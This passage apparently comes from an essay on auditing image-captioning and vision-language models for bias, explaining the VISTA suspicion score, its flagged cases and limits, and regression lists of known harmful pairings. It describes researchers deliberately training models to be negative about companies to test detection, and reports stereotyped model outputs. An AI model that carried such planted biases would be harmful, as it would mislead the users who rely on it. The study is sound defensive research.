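$$\text{Confidence}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\text{entropy}}{\log k}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\times\text{share of answers in the largest group}$$

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If all ten fall in one group, entropy is 0 and confidence is 1, but if all ten differ, confidence falls to 0.05.

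The second score, divergence, measures how far the model's spread of answers is from the average of the other five, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers multiply the two:

$$\text{Suspicion}=\text{Confidence}\times\text{Divergence}$$

They flag any case with a suspicion score of at least 0.6. Suppose a model always gives the same answer. If the other models give that answer a fifth of the time, the score is 0.78 and the case is flagged. If they give it three-fifths of the time, the score is 0.49 and the case passes. If the other models always give it too, the score is 0, even if the answer is offensive.

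This flagged 142 cases, or 1.2% of the total. Four people reviewed them, and a majority confirmed 137. One model, LLaVA-NeXT, accounted for 84 of the cases. In some, it linked a Black person's facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities, which an auditor of demeaning language might have predicted. It also described McDonald's almost entirely in terms of labour exploitation and unhealthy food, which probably no one would have included in a list of problem tags.

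To check that the method can find a bias, the researchers trained models to be negative about companies such as Boeing and Starbucks. *VISTA* detected 14 of the 15 altered models. It wrongly flagged one of 15 unaltered models, and two of 15 that had received similar training with neutral answers. The planted biases were strong and probably easier to detect than the subtle ones that models pick up from the web.

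*VISTA* presents its method as a way to select cases for human review and acknowledges that it will miss biases that most of the models share. For example, all six models were moderately negative about government surveillance, so none stood out. Missing shared biases is a serious weakness when looking for demeaning pairings, because models trained on similar web pages are likely to learn the same stereotypes.

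A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is harmful. The average suspicion score was 0.32 for pictures of white people and 0.30 for pictures of Black people, although stereotypes about the two groups cause different harms. LLaVA-1.5 was flagged for describing feminism positively in every answer. A model could also look suspicious because it is the only one that refuses to guess someone's character from a photograph, even if refusing is the right response.

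*VISTA* also needs a list, but of topics instead of forbidden answers. It helps when an auditor suspects that something is wrong with how models describe a group but can't predict which words they will use. It would not have revealed the problems with images of concentration camps or thermometers unless those were already among the topics.

### Why an incomplete list is still useful

Passing an audit can still be informative even though every list has gaps. Software engineers can't list every bug either, but they keep lists of the ones they know. Whenever they fix a bug, they add a regression test, which checks automatically that the bug has not come back in a later version.

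Vendors don't always tell customers what has changed when they update their models, and an update can introduce new problems. Clarifai's tagger, for instance, had started putting *angry* on neutral faces by 2021. An auditor can catch this kind of change with little effort by rerunning the same list of known harmful pairings on the same pictures after every update, though the list would miss a completely new insult.

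Once an error has been discovered, auditors can add it to their lists, and anyone can then test for it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues searched for four specific harms, including false mentions of weapons in captions of Black people. One reason they give for including this harm is the 2020 report of the thermometer error, which had surprised Google.

The new entry should be somewhat broader than the original error. If it contains only the thermometer photograph, a developer can fix that picture and leave the model just as likely to mistake a phone for a gun. Wang and colleagues similarly warn against designing a fix around one measure of a harm without checking the fix against other measures.

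For the thermometer, a sensible entry would include many handheld objects in hands of every skin tone, photographed in different places. It should also include real guns. After the 2020 report, Google began to show *gun* only when its software assigned the tag high confidence, and auditors could not tell from a test without guns whether the tagger had stopped recognising them.
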